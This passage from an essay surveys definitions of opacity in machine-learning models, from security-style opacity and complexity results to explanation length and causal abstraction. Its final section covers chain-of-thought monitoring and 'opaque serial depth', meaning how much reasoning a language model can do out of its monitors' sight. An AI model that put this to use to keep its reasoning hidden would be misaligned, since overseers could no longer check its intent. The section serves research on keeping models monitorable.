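Bérard and colleagues give the example of a shop that sometimes contacts a customer's bank before accepting a debit card, with a probability that depends on the amount. An eavesdropper can tell whether the shop contacted the bank and wants to know whether the customer spent more than 500 euros. With the probabilities they use, the measure is about 0.72.

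These measures provide the degrees of opacity that Humphreys' definition lacks. But they require probabilities, and a rejected applicant has no obvious way of knowing how likely each cut-off was.

### What it costs to check

For the lender, checking opacity means going through 101 cut-offs, but larger systems are much harder to check. The standard method tracks every state the system could be in, given what the observer has seen. If these are ever all secret states, the observer can infer the secret. A system with 30 states has about a billion possible sets of states, and each additional state doubles that number.

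*On Opacity Verification for Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) reports that verifying most versions of opacity is PSPACE-complete for finite systems. This makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with input size. Most complexity theorists think no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

In *Speed Me up if You Can*, Balun, Masopust and Osička (2023) tried to show that the known exponential algorithms for checking opacity are close to the best possible. They turned a logical formula with n variables into a system with 2n + 2 states that is opaque exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. A much faster way to check opacity would therefore give a much faster way to solve such formulas, contradicting the Exponential Time Hypothesis and its stronger version.

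Both hypotheses were shown to be false in October 2026, so this argument no longer rules out a much faster check for opacity, and whether one exists is open again. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that results that depended on the hypotheses aren't necessarily false. The new algorithm for formulas doesn't provide a faster check for opacity, because Balun, Masopust and Osička translate formulas into systems, not systems into formulas. The problem is still PSPACE-complete.

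For some richer models, no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a system is opaque. Yin lists general Petri nets, which can have infinitely many states, and timed automata, in which the observer can also learn from the timing of events. The same often holds for probabilistic systems if every possible observation must leave the secret less likely than some threshold.

### An observer without limits

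The observer in this definition knows all the possible runs and draws every conclusion that follows from what they see. Evidence logic also has unlimited reasoners, as an unwelcome side effect, but in security the assumption is deliberate, because a secret should be safe even from a very clever attacker. This assumption makes the definition unsuitable for much of the opacity in machine learning. Once a company has published all its model's parameters, only one model fits what the observer sees, so no fact about what the model computes is opaque, even if nobody understands the model.

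| Form | Is the fact in question opaque to the observer? |
|---|---|
| Concealment | Yes. Loomis's answers and scores fit many different weightings. |
| Missing skill | No. The published formula settles every score. |
| Scale | No. The observer can take in a trillion parameters. |
| Foreign representation | No. The weights settle how each hidden unit responds to every image. |
| Training history | Yes, if different training records could have produced the same formula. |
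| Link to the world | Yes, if the runs include different ways the disease could work. |
| Dependence on others, lost knowledge | No. The COBOL program is still there to read. |
| Missing tools or resources | No. The auditor has the model, and the observer needs no computing time. |
| Change over time | Yes, if the employee sees only the scores. No, if both versions are public. |

The definition describes concealment more precisely than the others because it applies to one fact at a time. Loomis could see his recorded answers but not how COMPAS weighed them, so under this definition only the weighing was opaque to him. The definition can also help a regulator decide how much a lender should disclose. If applicants only need to know whether the cut-off is above 630, the lender can tell them what happens to a score of 630 and keep the exact cut-off secret.

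This definition also handles lies better than the one based on evidence sets. Under that one, a vendor could make its loan software transparent by supplying a false manual. If the possible runs include some in which the vendor lies, the same manual appears in both honest and dishonest runs. The employee then cannot infer which formula the software uses, so the formula is opaque to her. But this works only if whoever describes the system thinks to include the dishonest runs.

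Under this definition, the biologist's decision tree counts as opaque because its predictions fit several biological mechanisms. The evidence-based definition could not classify it that way. By the same reasoning, a thermometer is opaque about the cause of a fever. Whether that classification is wrong depends on whether the cause is a sensible choice of "secret". The definition leaves that choice to the user, much as Humphreys leaves open what is relevant.

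The definition distinguishes facts that the observer lacks the evidence to infer from facts that somebody has the evidence for but cannot work out. It treats all reasons for missing evidence alike. Loomis would see the same answers and scores whether Northpointe had withheld its formula or lost it, so the definition describes both cases the same way.

One could instead limit the observer to realistic computing power, as Lakhnech and Mazare did with "cryptographic opacity". For example, a lender might publish its cut-off in encrypted form. An observer with unlimited time could try every key, but a real one could not. Lakhnech and Mazare proved that if a system's design is opaque in the ordinary sense and its encryption is secure, the system that uses this encryption is also secure against passive observers with limited computing power. Yin still lists attackers with limited computing power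 among the open problems for other kinds of system.

If the definition limited the observer's computing power, the results of some demanding analyses would count as opaque, such as the one the auditor lacks the computing power to run. The digit reader still wouldn't count as opaque, because a computer can calculate its answer to any image almost instantly. The engineer lacks a description of what the hidden units detect, and more computing power alone doesn't supply one.

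### Two million pages

Because the security definition assumes an unlimited observer, it also misses one kind of concealment. Suppose a regulator orders the lender to disclose its cut-off, and the lender delivers two million pages of documents, one of which contains the number. At a minute a page, reading them would take one person about 19 years of full-time work. Under the definition, the observer sees all the pages and can infer the cut-off, so it is no longer opaque, just as if the lender had sent only the number.

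Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi call it "strategic opacity" when an organisation hides something by releasing too much information, and "inadvertent opacity" when this happens without intent. Complicated language can have a similar effect. *Reluctant Disclosure and Transparency* argues that firms may deliberately make their environmental disclosures hard to understand, which obscures bad news and makes readers work harder. But complexity alone does not prove bad intent, since managers sometimes use complex disclosures to obscure things and sometimes to convey more information (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022, *Strategic complexity in disclosure*).

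The definition can cover the two million pages if we count as seen only the pages the observer has time to read. Suppose the regulator's auditor can read 10,000 pages in a month, and the cut-off could be on any page. The auditor then has a one in 200 chance of finding it. If the auditor doesn't find it, the cut-off remains opaque, because a lender with a different cut-off could have produced the same 10,000 pages. A search tool might find the cut-off in seconds, and we would then have to count the search results as seen too.

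This repair works for facts that people haven't yet read, but someone must decide how much the observer can read. It doesn't help with facts that people cannot work out from what they have read, as can happen to an engineer who has read all the digit reader's parameters.

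## Opacity as size and as the cost of explaining

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard defines opacity by what human experts can work out about a network. An observer with unlimited time and reasoning power could work out anything about it from its published parameters, but people can't. A deep network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters came from its training data. These two kinds of explanation resemble two ways a doctor can justify a diagnosis of cancer, by pointing to a patch on an X-ray or by mentioning earlier patients who had the same symptoms and turned out to have cancer.

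### Adding one property at a time

Writers have attributed the opacity of deep networks to five properties. Deep networks are large and non-linear. They are continuous, meaning that they compute with values such as 0.37 and not only with yes or no. They are "instrumental", Søgaard's word for relying on internal quantities to which nobody has assigned a meaning. They also learn incrementally, from one small batch of data after another, in a random order.

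Søgaard asks which of these properties is enough to make a model opaque. Removing one from a network would not answer this, because the others might keep the network opaque. Søgaard therefore adds one property to a small transparent model and checks whether the model becomes opaque. The starting models include a decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies probabilities obtained by counting, such as the share of positive reviews that contain the word "good".

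These models become inference-opaque as they get larger. A classifier might call a 50-word film review positive because four positive words outweigh two negative ones. In a very long review, it may have to weigh thousands of positive words against thousands of negative ones, more than anyone can keep in mind. But size does not make naive Bayes training-opaque, because anyone can recalculate one of its parameters by counting in the training data, even if there are a million others.

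Some people would not call a large naive Bayes classifier opaque, since they can inspect its parameters one at a time. The philosopher John Zerilli calls a model "fathomable" if a person can contemplate all of it at once and "intelligible" if they can inspect it piece by piece, and he thinks large linear models remain intelligible. Søgaard replies that a decision may have no short explanation because too many features contributed to it. Whether a short explanation exists depends on the input as well as the model. For example, a spam filter's verdict on a ten-word message can have a short explanation even if the filter has weights for 50,000 words.

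Continuity fails the test. A tree that asks whether someone is taller than six feet and older than 15 uses continuous values, and anyone can follow it. Non-linearity fails too, since decision trees are already non-linear. The non-linear functions in networks are often as simple as a tax system in which the rate changes above a threshold. Søgaard gives an example with two steps:

f(x) = 3x + 4 if x is above 30, otherwise x

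g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) is above 15, otherwise x

The function reduces to three cases. If x is at most 15, neither step changes it and the result is x. If x is between 15 and 30, only the second step changes it and the result is 4x + 3. If x is above 30, both steps change it and the result is 4(3x + 4) + 3, or 12x + 19. A longer chain is harder to follow, but Søgaard attributes the difficulty to its length.

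Instrumentality fails on similar grounds. A decision tree that splits on an object's mass is no less clear because mass is a combination of volume and density. Søgaard admits that a combination of very many inputs can be hard to understand, and again attributes this to size. But mass is a convenient example, because physicists have named it and know what it does. Each hidden unit in Burrell's digit reader combines 400 pixels. A unit that detected a horizontal bar would have just as many weights and everyone would understand it, so the number of weights can't be the whole reason nobody understands the actual units.

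Building a network incrementally makes no difference to its inference-opacity. A network's random starting values could, by an extraordinary coincidence, be identical to a trained network's final values. The two networks would be equally easy or hard to understand, although one had no training.

However, incrementality can be enough for training-opacity. A perceptron, for example, is a linear classifier that changes its parameters only when it makes a mistake. Say it predicts that a borrower will repay if w × income + b is above zero, and both w and b start at zero. Whenever it wrongly predicts a default, it adds the borrower's income to w and 1 to b. Its training data consist of two borrowers who repaid, with incomes of 1 and 3 (in tens of thousands of euros). If the poorer borrower comes first, the perceptron makes a mistake, ends up with w = 1 and b = 1, and classifies the other borrower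 correctly. If the richer one comes first, it ends up with w = 3 and b = 1. Naive Bayes would get the same counts from these borrowers in either order.

Developers often fail to store the order of the training records, or they delete it after training, so even a model with two parameters can be training-opaque. Some incremental procedures are exceptions because they produce the same model whatever the order. One is ID5R, which updates a decision tree one record at a time.

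Søgaard's conclusion needs a qualification, because order-sensitive training makes a model opaque only if the record of the starting values and the order is missing or too long to follow. With two borrowers, a developer who has kept that record can rerun the training, and the rerun explains both parameters completely. A log of a much longer training run could be complete and still be too long to follow.

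### Do the properties combine?

Testing the properties separately could miss an effect they have together. Søgaard replies that not all deep networks have all five, since some use only binary parameters and others leave out the non-linear functions. All the relevant networks are large, instrumental and incremental, but so are online random forests, which are collections of decision trees that learn from a stream of data. Small online random forests are easy to understand, so being both instrumental and incremental does not make a model inference-opaque. Søgaard has also found no small inference-opaque model in the literature, and suggests that there may be none.

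That hypothesis looks doubtful if we extend Søgaard's two-step function. A chain of ten steps, each with one threshold and two straight lines, contains only 50 numbers. Each step can double the number of cases, so the chain can have as many as 1,024, while a linear model with 50 numbers has only one case. An expert could calculate any output of the chain in a few minutes, but unless the cases formed a pattern, explaining why it gives its outputs "in general" would mean listing every case. Size may be sufficient for inference-opacity, as Søgaard says, but the size at which a model becomes opaque depends on how its parts interact.

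### The price of an answer

Computer scientists have studied such interactions by asking how hard it is for a computer to explain a model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that lets software reject papers. If a rejected author asks for an explanation, the journal could answer different questions about the decision. It might say that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough, that it rejects every paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, or that it accepts only one in 20 papers that do not cite the journal.

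The method is to fix one question and compare how hard it is to answer for different classes of models. If the question is easier to answer for linear models than for neural networks, linear models are more interpretable with respect to that question. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) turns this into a yes-or-no criterion, under which a model is interpretable if a computer can find an explanation efficiently.

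Suppose a lender's linear model starts at −4 and adds 3 points for a job, 2 for owning a home and 2 for a guarantor. It accepts anyone with at least zero points. An applicant with none of these has −4 points and wants to know the fewest changes that would get the loan. The computer sorts the features by their points and adds them from the top. A job brings the applicant to −1, and owning a home then brings the total to 1, so the answer is two changes. The same method works with thousands of features. In a neural network, the effect of one change can depend on all the others, so sorting does not work. With 1,000 yes-or-no features, there are about 166 million ways to change three of them and more than 10²³ ways to change ten.

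Barceló and colleagues compare linear models and networks with decision diagrams, which are flow charts that test each feature at most once on any path. Decision trees are a special case. They state their results using standard classes of difficulty. A computer can solve a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, and NP-complete if it is among the hardest of these. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a counterexample instead. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because checking a proposed solution quickly would require instant answers to NP problems. #P-complete problems require counting solutions.

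| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Are these features enough to settle the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that is enough? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get a "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

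Networks are never easier than the other two, which agrees with what most people in the field believe. Linear models are easier than decision diagrams on the third question but harder on the fourth. Linear models and networks tie on the fourth question, but a computer can quickly find a good approximation to the number for linear models and probably can't for networks.

The comparison concerns the worst cases in a class of models as the models grow, so it does not show how hard a particular bank's network is to explain. A network with three yes-or-no inputs, for example, has only eight input combinations, which anyone can list. The approach also differs from Søgaard's on size, since a linear model with a million features is inference-opaque for Søgaard but easy to explain on this approach. Barceló and colleagues do not present their notion as definitive, and they point out that its results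 depend on which questions one picks.

### What the results assume

Mathematicians have proved every entry in the table without unproven assumptions, but concluding that one class of models is strictly harder to explain than another does require them. Most of these conclusions need only P ≠ NP, the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm solves NP-complete problems. If it is true, networks are harder to explain than linear models on the first three questions and harder than decision diagrams on the first, second and fourth. Concluding that networks are harder than diagrams on the third question requires the stronger assumption that NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ.

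The questions are already hard for networks with a few layers, so the usual complexity classes don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues use a finer hierarchy of classes, known as W(Maj). On the further assumption that all its levels differ, they prove that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. The result covers only networks whose parameters have few digits. It supports the common belief that depth adds to opacity, but it doesn't show that a network with seven layers is more opaque than one with six.

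The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not change Barceló and colleagues' conclusions, because P versus NP is still open, as Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). The new algorithm for 3-SAT is still far from running in polynomial time.

Finer claims about running times did lose their support and now need another argument. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) assumed both the hypothesis and its stronger version, which it described as widely believed. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) also relied on the hypothesis for lower bounds on running times. According to the references in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Pasin Manurangsi posted a new version of an older paper on 27 October 2026, changing "ETH-hardness" in the title to "Almost-ETH-hardness".

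The new algorithm is unlikely to make networks easier to explain. Fortnow pointed out on Computational Complexity that it brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The usual method of translating a question about a network also adds variables, for the steps of the network's computation. Fortnow also expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method practical 3-SAT solvers already use.

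### Interactions and averages

Research since 2020 has complicated the ranking of models. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) found that lists of if-then rules are much harder to explain than decision trees, even though they look simpler. This is a worst-case result about what can happen as lists grow. It doesn't make the three-rule list that matched COMPAS harder to explain, because three rules are easy to check.

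Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, studied models that fall between linear models and unrestricted networks. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. Finding the smallest set of features that determines the model's output takes a number of checks that grows in proportion to the number of features, although each check can itself be hard. If each small network may use several features, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as hard as for networks in general, even with a fixed limit on the number of features per network.

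An example from Refaeli and colleagues shows where the difficulty comes from. Two small networks share a feature. Changing it raises the first network's result from −2 to 3 and lowers the second's from 3 to −2, so the total is 1 either way and the feature doesn't matter. But adding the worst result of each network separately gives −4, which is impossible because the feature cannot have both values at once. Refaeli and colleagues use this pessimistic calculation as a shortcut. It may list more features than necessary, but the features it lists are always enough. Their theorem gives the objection to Søgaard some support, because the problem became harder from letting features interact, not from adding more of them.

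How hard a model is to explain depends as much on whether someone wants to explain one decision or its general behaviour as on the kind of model. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) look for sets of features that probably determine the output, and for sets where removing any features would lower that probability below a chosen threshold. Finding such a set for a single decision is NP-hard even for decision trees. When the probability is averaged over a fixed dataset, an algorithm can find one in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network.

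The reason is that adding a fact can make the explanation of a single decision worse, but never makes explanations worse on average. Suppose a lender accepts everyone who has no past default or who has a guarantor, and all four combinations are equally common. One accepted applicant has both a past default and a guarantor. If we know nothing about this applicant, the chance of acceptance is 3/4. If we know only about the past default, it falls to 1/2. Now average over all applicants the chance that someone who shares the known facts gets the same decision. This average is 0.625 if we know nothing, 0.75 if we know about past defaults, and 1 if we know both facts. A computer can therefore start with all the facts and remove them one at a time until removing any other would lower the average too far. For a single decision, this method can stop too early, because removing one fact may make the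 explanation worse and removing another may then make it better.

The general behaviour of a network can be easier to explain than one decision by a decision tree, but it would be odd to call it more transparent. The explanation of the network gives only the features that usually determine the output, and a rejected applicant would learn little from it.

### How long an explanation has to be

An answer that a computer finds quickly may still be too long to read. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and measures its complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. This length is called Kolmogorov complexity. Rao defines two quantities for a model:

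ε(k) = the smallest error of any explanation with at most k bits

κ(δ) = the smallest number of bits that gets the error down to δ

They describe the same trade-off from two sides, since ε(k) is at most δ exactly when k is at least κ(δ). Suppose the best 100-bit rule disagrees with a bank's model on ten per cent of applicants, and the best 400-bit rule on three per cent. Someone who can take in only 100 bits has to accept the ten per cent error, while getting the error down to three per cent means reading 400 bits. We could define a model as opaque to a person if κ(δ) is larger than they can manage, where δ is the error they are willing to accept.

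An explanation with no error must be at least as long as the shortest program for the model itself, so any shorter explanation is wrong about something. Most conceivable classifiers have no short explanation of this kind. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible classifiers, but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of at most 100 bits. But trained models are not a random selection from these classifiers, because training fits them to regularities in their data.

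Søgaard illustrates the same trade-off with summaries of *The Lord of the Rings*. A one-page summary has to leave things out, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. Researchers can often remove 19 out of 20 parameters from a network and lose little accuracy, but a network that started with a million parameters still has 50,000.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves a limit that also takes the model's performance into account. Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation can use it to predict the model's outputs. To recover the correct output, they then need only a correction, which is short if the model is good and long if it is bad. The explanation and the correction together therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the correct output given the input. For example, if that description takes a million bits and the correction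 takes 200,000, the explanation needs about 800,000 bits, which is 100,000 characters, or some 50 pages.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that a good model in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both completely faithful and interpretable, and recommend explaining only the parts of its behaviour that matter for the application. The limit is strong for long texts and images but almost uninformative for a single yes-or-no decision, because the correct answer is only one bit long. A useful bound would require pooling many such decisions. The limit also does not rule out a short explanation of why one applicant was refused. Rao likewise finds that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs.

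Rao disagrees with Suzuki and Wang about what length measures. Rao equates Kolmogorov complexity with the least mental effort it takes to understand a function. Suzuki and Wang claim only that being short is necessary for an explanation to be interpretable, not that it is sufficient. Their more cautious position is right. A few lines of code can exactly describe an untrained network whose trillion parameters all come from a random number generator with a known starting value, but they would not help anyone say why the network gives a particular output. By Rao's measure, this network is simpler than many networks with a few thousand trained parameters.

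### An algorithm for every network

Faithfulness is as hard to define as simplicity. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes one demanding approach as a common language for research on the insides of networks. Under this approach, a simple algorithm explains a network if changing the network's internal values has the same effect as changing the matching steps of the algorithm. This requirement is meant to exclude "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with how a model works.

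*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this requirement can be empty. In one of its tasks, a sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and later says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order of the names and then picks one. To test it, researchers run the model on one sentence, replace some internal values with those from another sentence, and check whether the answer changes as it would in the algorithm. To decide which internal values correspond to the recorded order, they first train a map from the model's values to the algorithm's.

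If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. Sutter and colleagues prove this under mild assumptions, such as that no layer loses information about the input. Their proof shows only that a suitable map exists, but in experiments they also found such maps, even for networks that do not solve the task. With a complicated map, the algorithm for Juana and Kristi perfectly matched untrained language models with random parameters. It also matched small trained models that fail at the task.

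A complicated map itself performs the computation that the network is supposed to perform. Similarly, a codebook as long as a novel can translate any novel into any other, but the first novel does not contain the second. One remedy is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues used only linear maps, the fit was close to perfect only for the fully trained model. However, some networks may store information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Counting the map's length as part of the explanation would at least make explanations that rely on trivial matches longer. The theorem does not affect Cammarata's claims about single neurons, which do not rely on a map.

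### The nine forms

These definitions assume that somebody has the model and knows how to read it, so they suit opacity that comes from a model's size but miss several other forms.

| Form | Søgaard's two kinds | Cost of answering a question | Length of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | No. Experts could understand the formula. | No | No. The formula is short. |
| Missing skill | No. Only experts count. | No | No |
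| Scale | Yes, inference-opaque | Yes for networks, often no for linear models | Yes, if no short program comes close enough |
| Foreign representation | Yes, but Søgaard attributes it to size | No. The answer lists pixels, not what a unit detects. | Only if the unit has no short description |
| Training history | Yes, training-opaque | No | No |
| Link to the world | No | No | No |
| Dependence on others, lost knowledge | No, if any expert can still read COBOL | No | Only if the program is long |
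| Missing tools or resources | Yes, if inspection alone is not enough | Yes, if we add the auditor's budget | No. It ignores the time needed to find the explanation. |
| Change over time | Not if experts understand the new version | Only with a new question about both versions | Only if we explain the difference between versions |

Søgaard's pair of definitions is the best at separating kinds of opacity. If a bank buys a three-parameter formula without any records, its model is training-opaque but not inference-opaque. A naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters is inference-opaque but not training-opaque. The bank needs the records, while the classifier's users need a smaller model. The other two approaches separate models within the single row for scale, which no other definition so far has done without someone stipulating which models count as opaque.

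We could extend the measure of length to cover opacity that comes from missing skill. Changing the programming language changes a function's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Rao can ignore this number because it is negligible for very complex functions. But for an applicant who has never learned to read formulas, the translation is a course in algebra, which is far longer than the bank's formula. If we count the translation, the measure correctly classes the formula as opaque to the applicant and transparent to the engineer. We can't extend the measure to concealment in this way, because the shortest program for the formula has the same length whether the bank publishes the formula or keeps it secret.

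## Opacity as computation between readable steps

Many language models write a chain of thought, text that sets out intermediate reasoning, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can check this text for an intent to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will escape them. How much escapes depends partly on how much a model can work out without writing anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this by a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through a readable intermediate step.

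The idea comes from the structure of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. A transformer produces one token per pass, and during a pass information only moves up through a fixed number of layers. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token, which the next pass reads. A calculation with more steps than fit into one pass therefore has to go through the text.

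### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent the whole computation as a graph. Each node does one simple operation, either combining two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applying a function to one number. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output, so operations done in parallel don't add to it. Adding eight numbers has depth three, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the four results in pairs, and then add the last two. In general, adding n numbers has depth log₂ n, rounded up.

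The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit has only one input, so it needs one multiplication and one replacement: 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers at once, adds them in two rounds and makes the replacement: 4 steps.
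- The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition: 3 steps.

The longest path has 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. Suppose the network runs ten times, writing down its output each time and reading it back in as its next input. The whole computation is 90 steps long. If the numbers it writes count as readable, the longest stretch between readable nodes is still 9 steps, so the opaque serial depth is 9. Otherwise, it is 90.

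The figures 9 and 90 are upper bounds, because the definition refers to the shallowest graph that computes the same function, and there is no practical way to search all graphs. The definition also limits the graph's size, since a huge table of precomputed answers would otherwise make any network shallow. The true depth can be much lower than the bound. In this example, the output is one straight line for positive inputs and another for negative ones, and the definition allows any such function of a single number as one operation, so the network's true depth is 1. Language models have far too many inputs for this shortcut, but their published figures are also upper bounds.

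For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only the tokens as readable and get these bounds at the maximum text length:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, looking up a token takes 19 steps. Each of the 22 layers that attend to only 512 tokens takes 169 steps, each of the four that attend to the whole text takes 181, and choosing the next token takes 29. Doubling the length of the text adds eight steps. Depth also differs from parameter count, since the largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

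Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates such bounds in seconds from a model's code, before training. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than those calculated by hand. They also used it on a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small networks in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. The program gave this model a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They concluded that the mixture-of-experts design probably lowers depth.

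That is plausible, since experts run in parallel, so adding more of them adds parameters but hardly any steps. But the comparison is weak evidence for it, because the first model had 28 layers and the second had 48. Scaling Gemma's figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,600, so the number of layers alone accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap. The text lengths also differed (512 tokens against 128,000), but by the formula for Gemma 3 12B, this accounts for only 128 steps.

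A later use of the program gave the opposite result. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report a bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B, which has experts, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which doesn't. They explain that the program counts the steps for sorting tokens by expert, although the model later undoes this sorting and needs it only for speed. Bounds from this program can't yet show whether experts make models shallower.

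### What counts as readable

Calculating a depth requires first deciding which nodes are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two tests, but admit that neither is a precise definition. The first is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node's content alone. The second is what training optimised the node for. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people should mean roughly what it would if a person had written it. This becomes less certain if developers then train the model heavily to solve hard problems, because that training rewards any text that helps, whether or not people can follow it.

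The decision matters a lot for designs that feed a model's internal numbers back into it instead of tokens. If these numbers are unreadable, the computation in a model that reasons for 1,000 steps before answering is about 1,000 times as deep as in one pass. If the model can also store unreadable numbers in permanent memory and build on them later, its design sets no limit on the depth.

Google's DiffusionGemma is a real model for which the decision is hard. It doesn't write from left to right. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together, in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens it considers likely. Engels and colleagues calculated its bound both ways, at a text length of 256,000 tokens:

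| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most | Compared with Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if what passes between steps is readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if it is not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last figure is a worst case. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would make it about seven to ten times as deep as Gemma.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the lower figure is justified. They first removed almost everything from the blended numbers except the tokens the model gave a probability above three per cent. The model's scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science stayed about the same, so it apparently didn't need the rest. They then examined these tokens in answers to 800 prompts from real users. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85 per cent matched or resembled a token that ended up at that position or nearby.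 Most of what the model passes on therefore seems to be guesses at its final text.

This is good evidence that the blended numbers are mostly readable, but a depth of 23,571 requires them to be readable throughout. Up to 15 per cent of the tokens in the early steps fitted none of the categories. The performance tests also measured only averages. Engels and colleagues say that the argument is "not airtight", and they leave open whether the model needs the information they removed to solve particular problems.

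Even readable steps may not explain how a model gets from one to the next. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. After the fourth step, the canvas contained the answer 9. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. In another task, it had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it, so someone reading only the finished text would not see the 3.

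Engels and colleagues therefore distinguish understanding the snapshots of a computation from understanding the process that connects them. Opaque serial depth concerns only the snapshots, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. A reader who has all of DiffusionGemma's snapshots could still be like Beisbart's Susan, who has checked every step of a simulation but doesn't understand why one value led to another.

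The recent research on neurons also raises the question of readability for ordinary transformers. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one describable job, and we generously count every neuron in the smallest Gemma 3 model as readable, the model's bound falls from 4,490 to about 2,900, based on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figures for each part of a layer. It doesn't fall further because a path can run through the attention part of every layer without passing through a neuron.

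### Rooted in natural language

In September 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, proposed a version that leaves less to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, replace "interpretable" with "natural-language-rooted". A node is rooted if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce its output there by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
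- The node can produce only tokens that got their meaning from that first training.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats these tokens as some other kind of data.

Training therefore must not send corrections back through the node, as it does through a hidden layer, because such small adjustments could give the output a meaning no person would recognise.

A company can work out the depth before training, from the planned architecture, training method and use, whereas testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning requires a finished model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the size of the graph grow "polynomially" with the number of parameters, which has a clear meaning for a family of ever larger networks but not for a single network. Sheffield and colleagues instead set a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations.

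It also counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as one operation, so the smallest Gemma 3 model now has a depth of at most 1,954 instead of 4,490, although the model is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues advise companies with secret designs to report depth as a multiple of a public model's, which avoids most of this problem. The new rule makes the measure useless for small models. The toy loan model has a depth of 1 because it has only two inputs, income and age, and any other model with two inputs also has a depth of 1, however complicated its formula.

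Some designs are classified in opposite ways by the two versions. Sheffield and colleagues class DiffusionGemma as deep because the blended numbers are not tokens and the model never learned to produce them by imitating people. They think research on reading such numbers is worthwhile but expect it to work less well as models grow. Another design passes on the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these probabilities as readable because they are still about tokens, but Sheffield and colleagues don't. A text diffusion model that passes on only tokens counts as shallow in both versions, though Sheffield and colleagues suspect its reasoning would be harder to follow than ordinary chains of thought.

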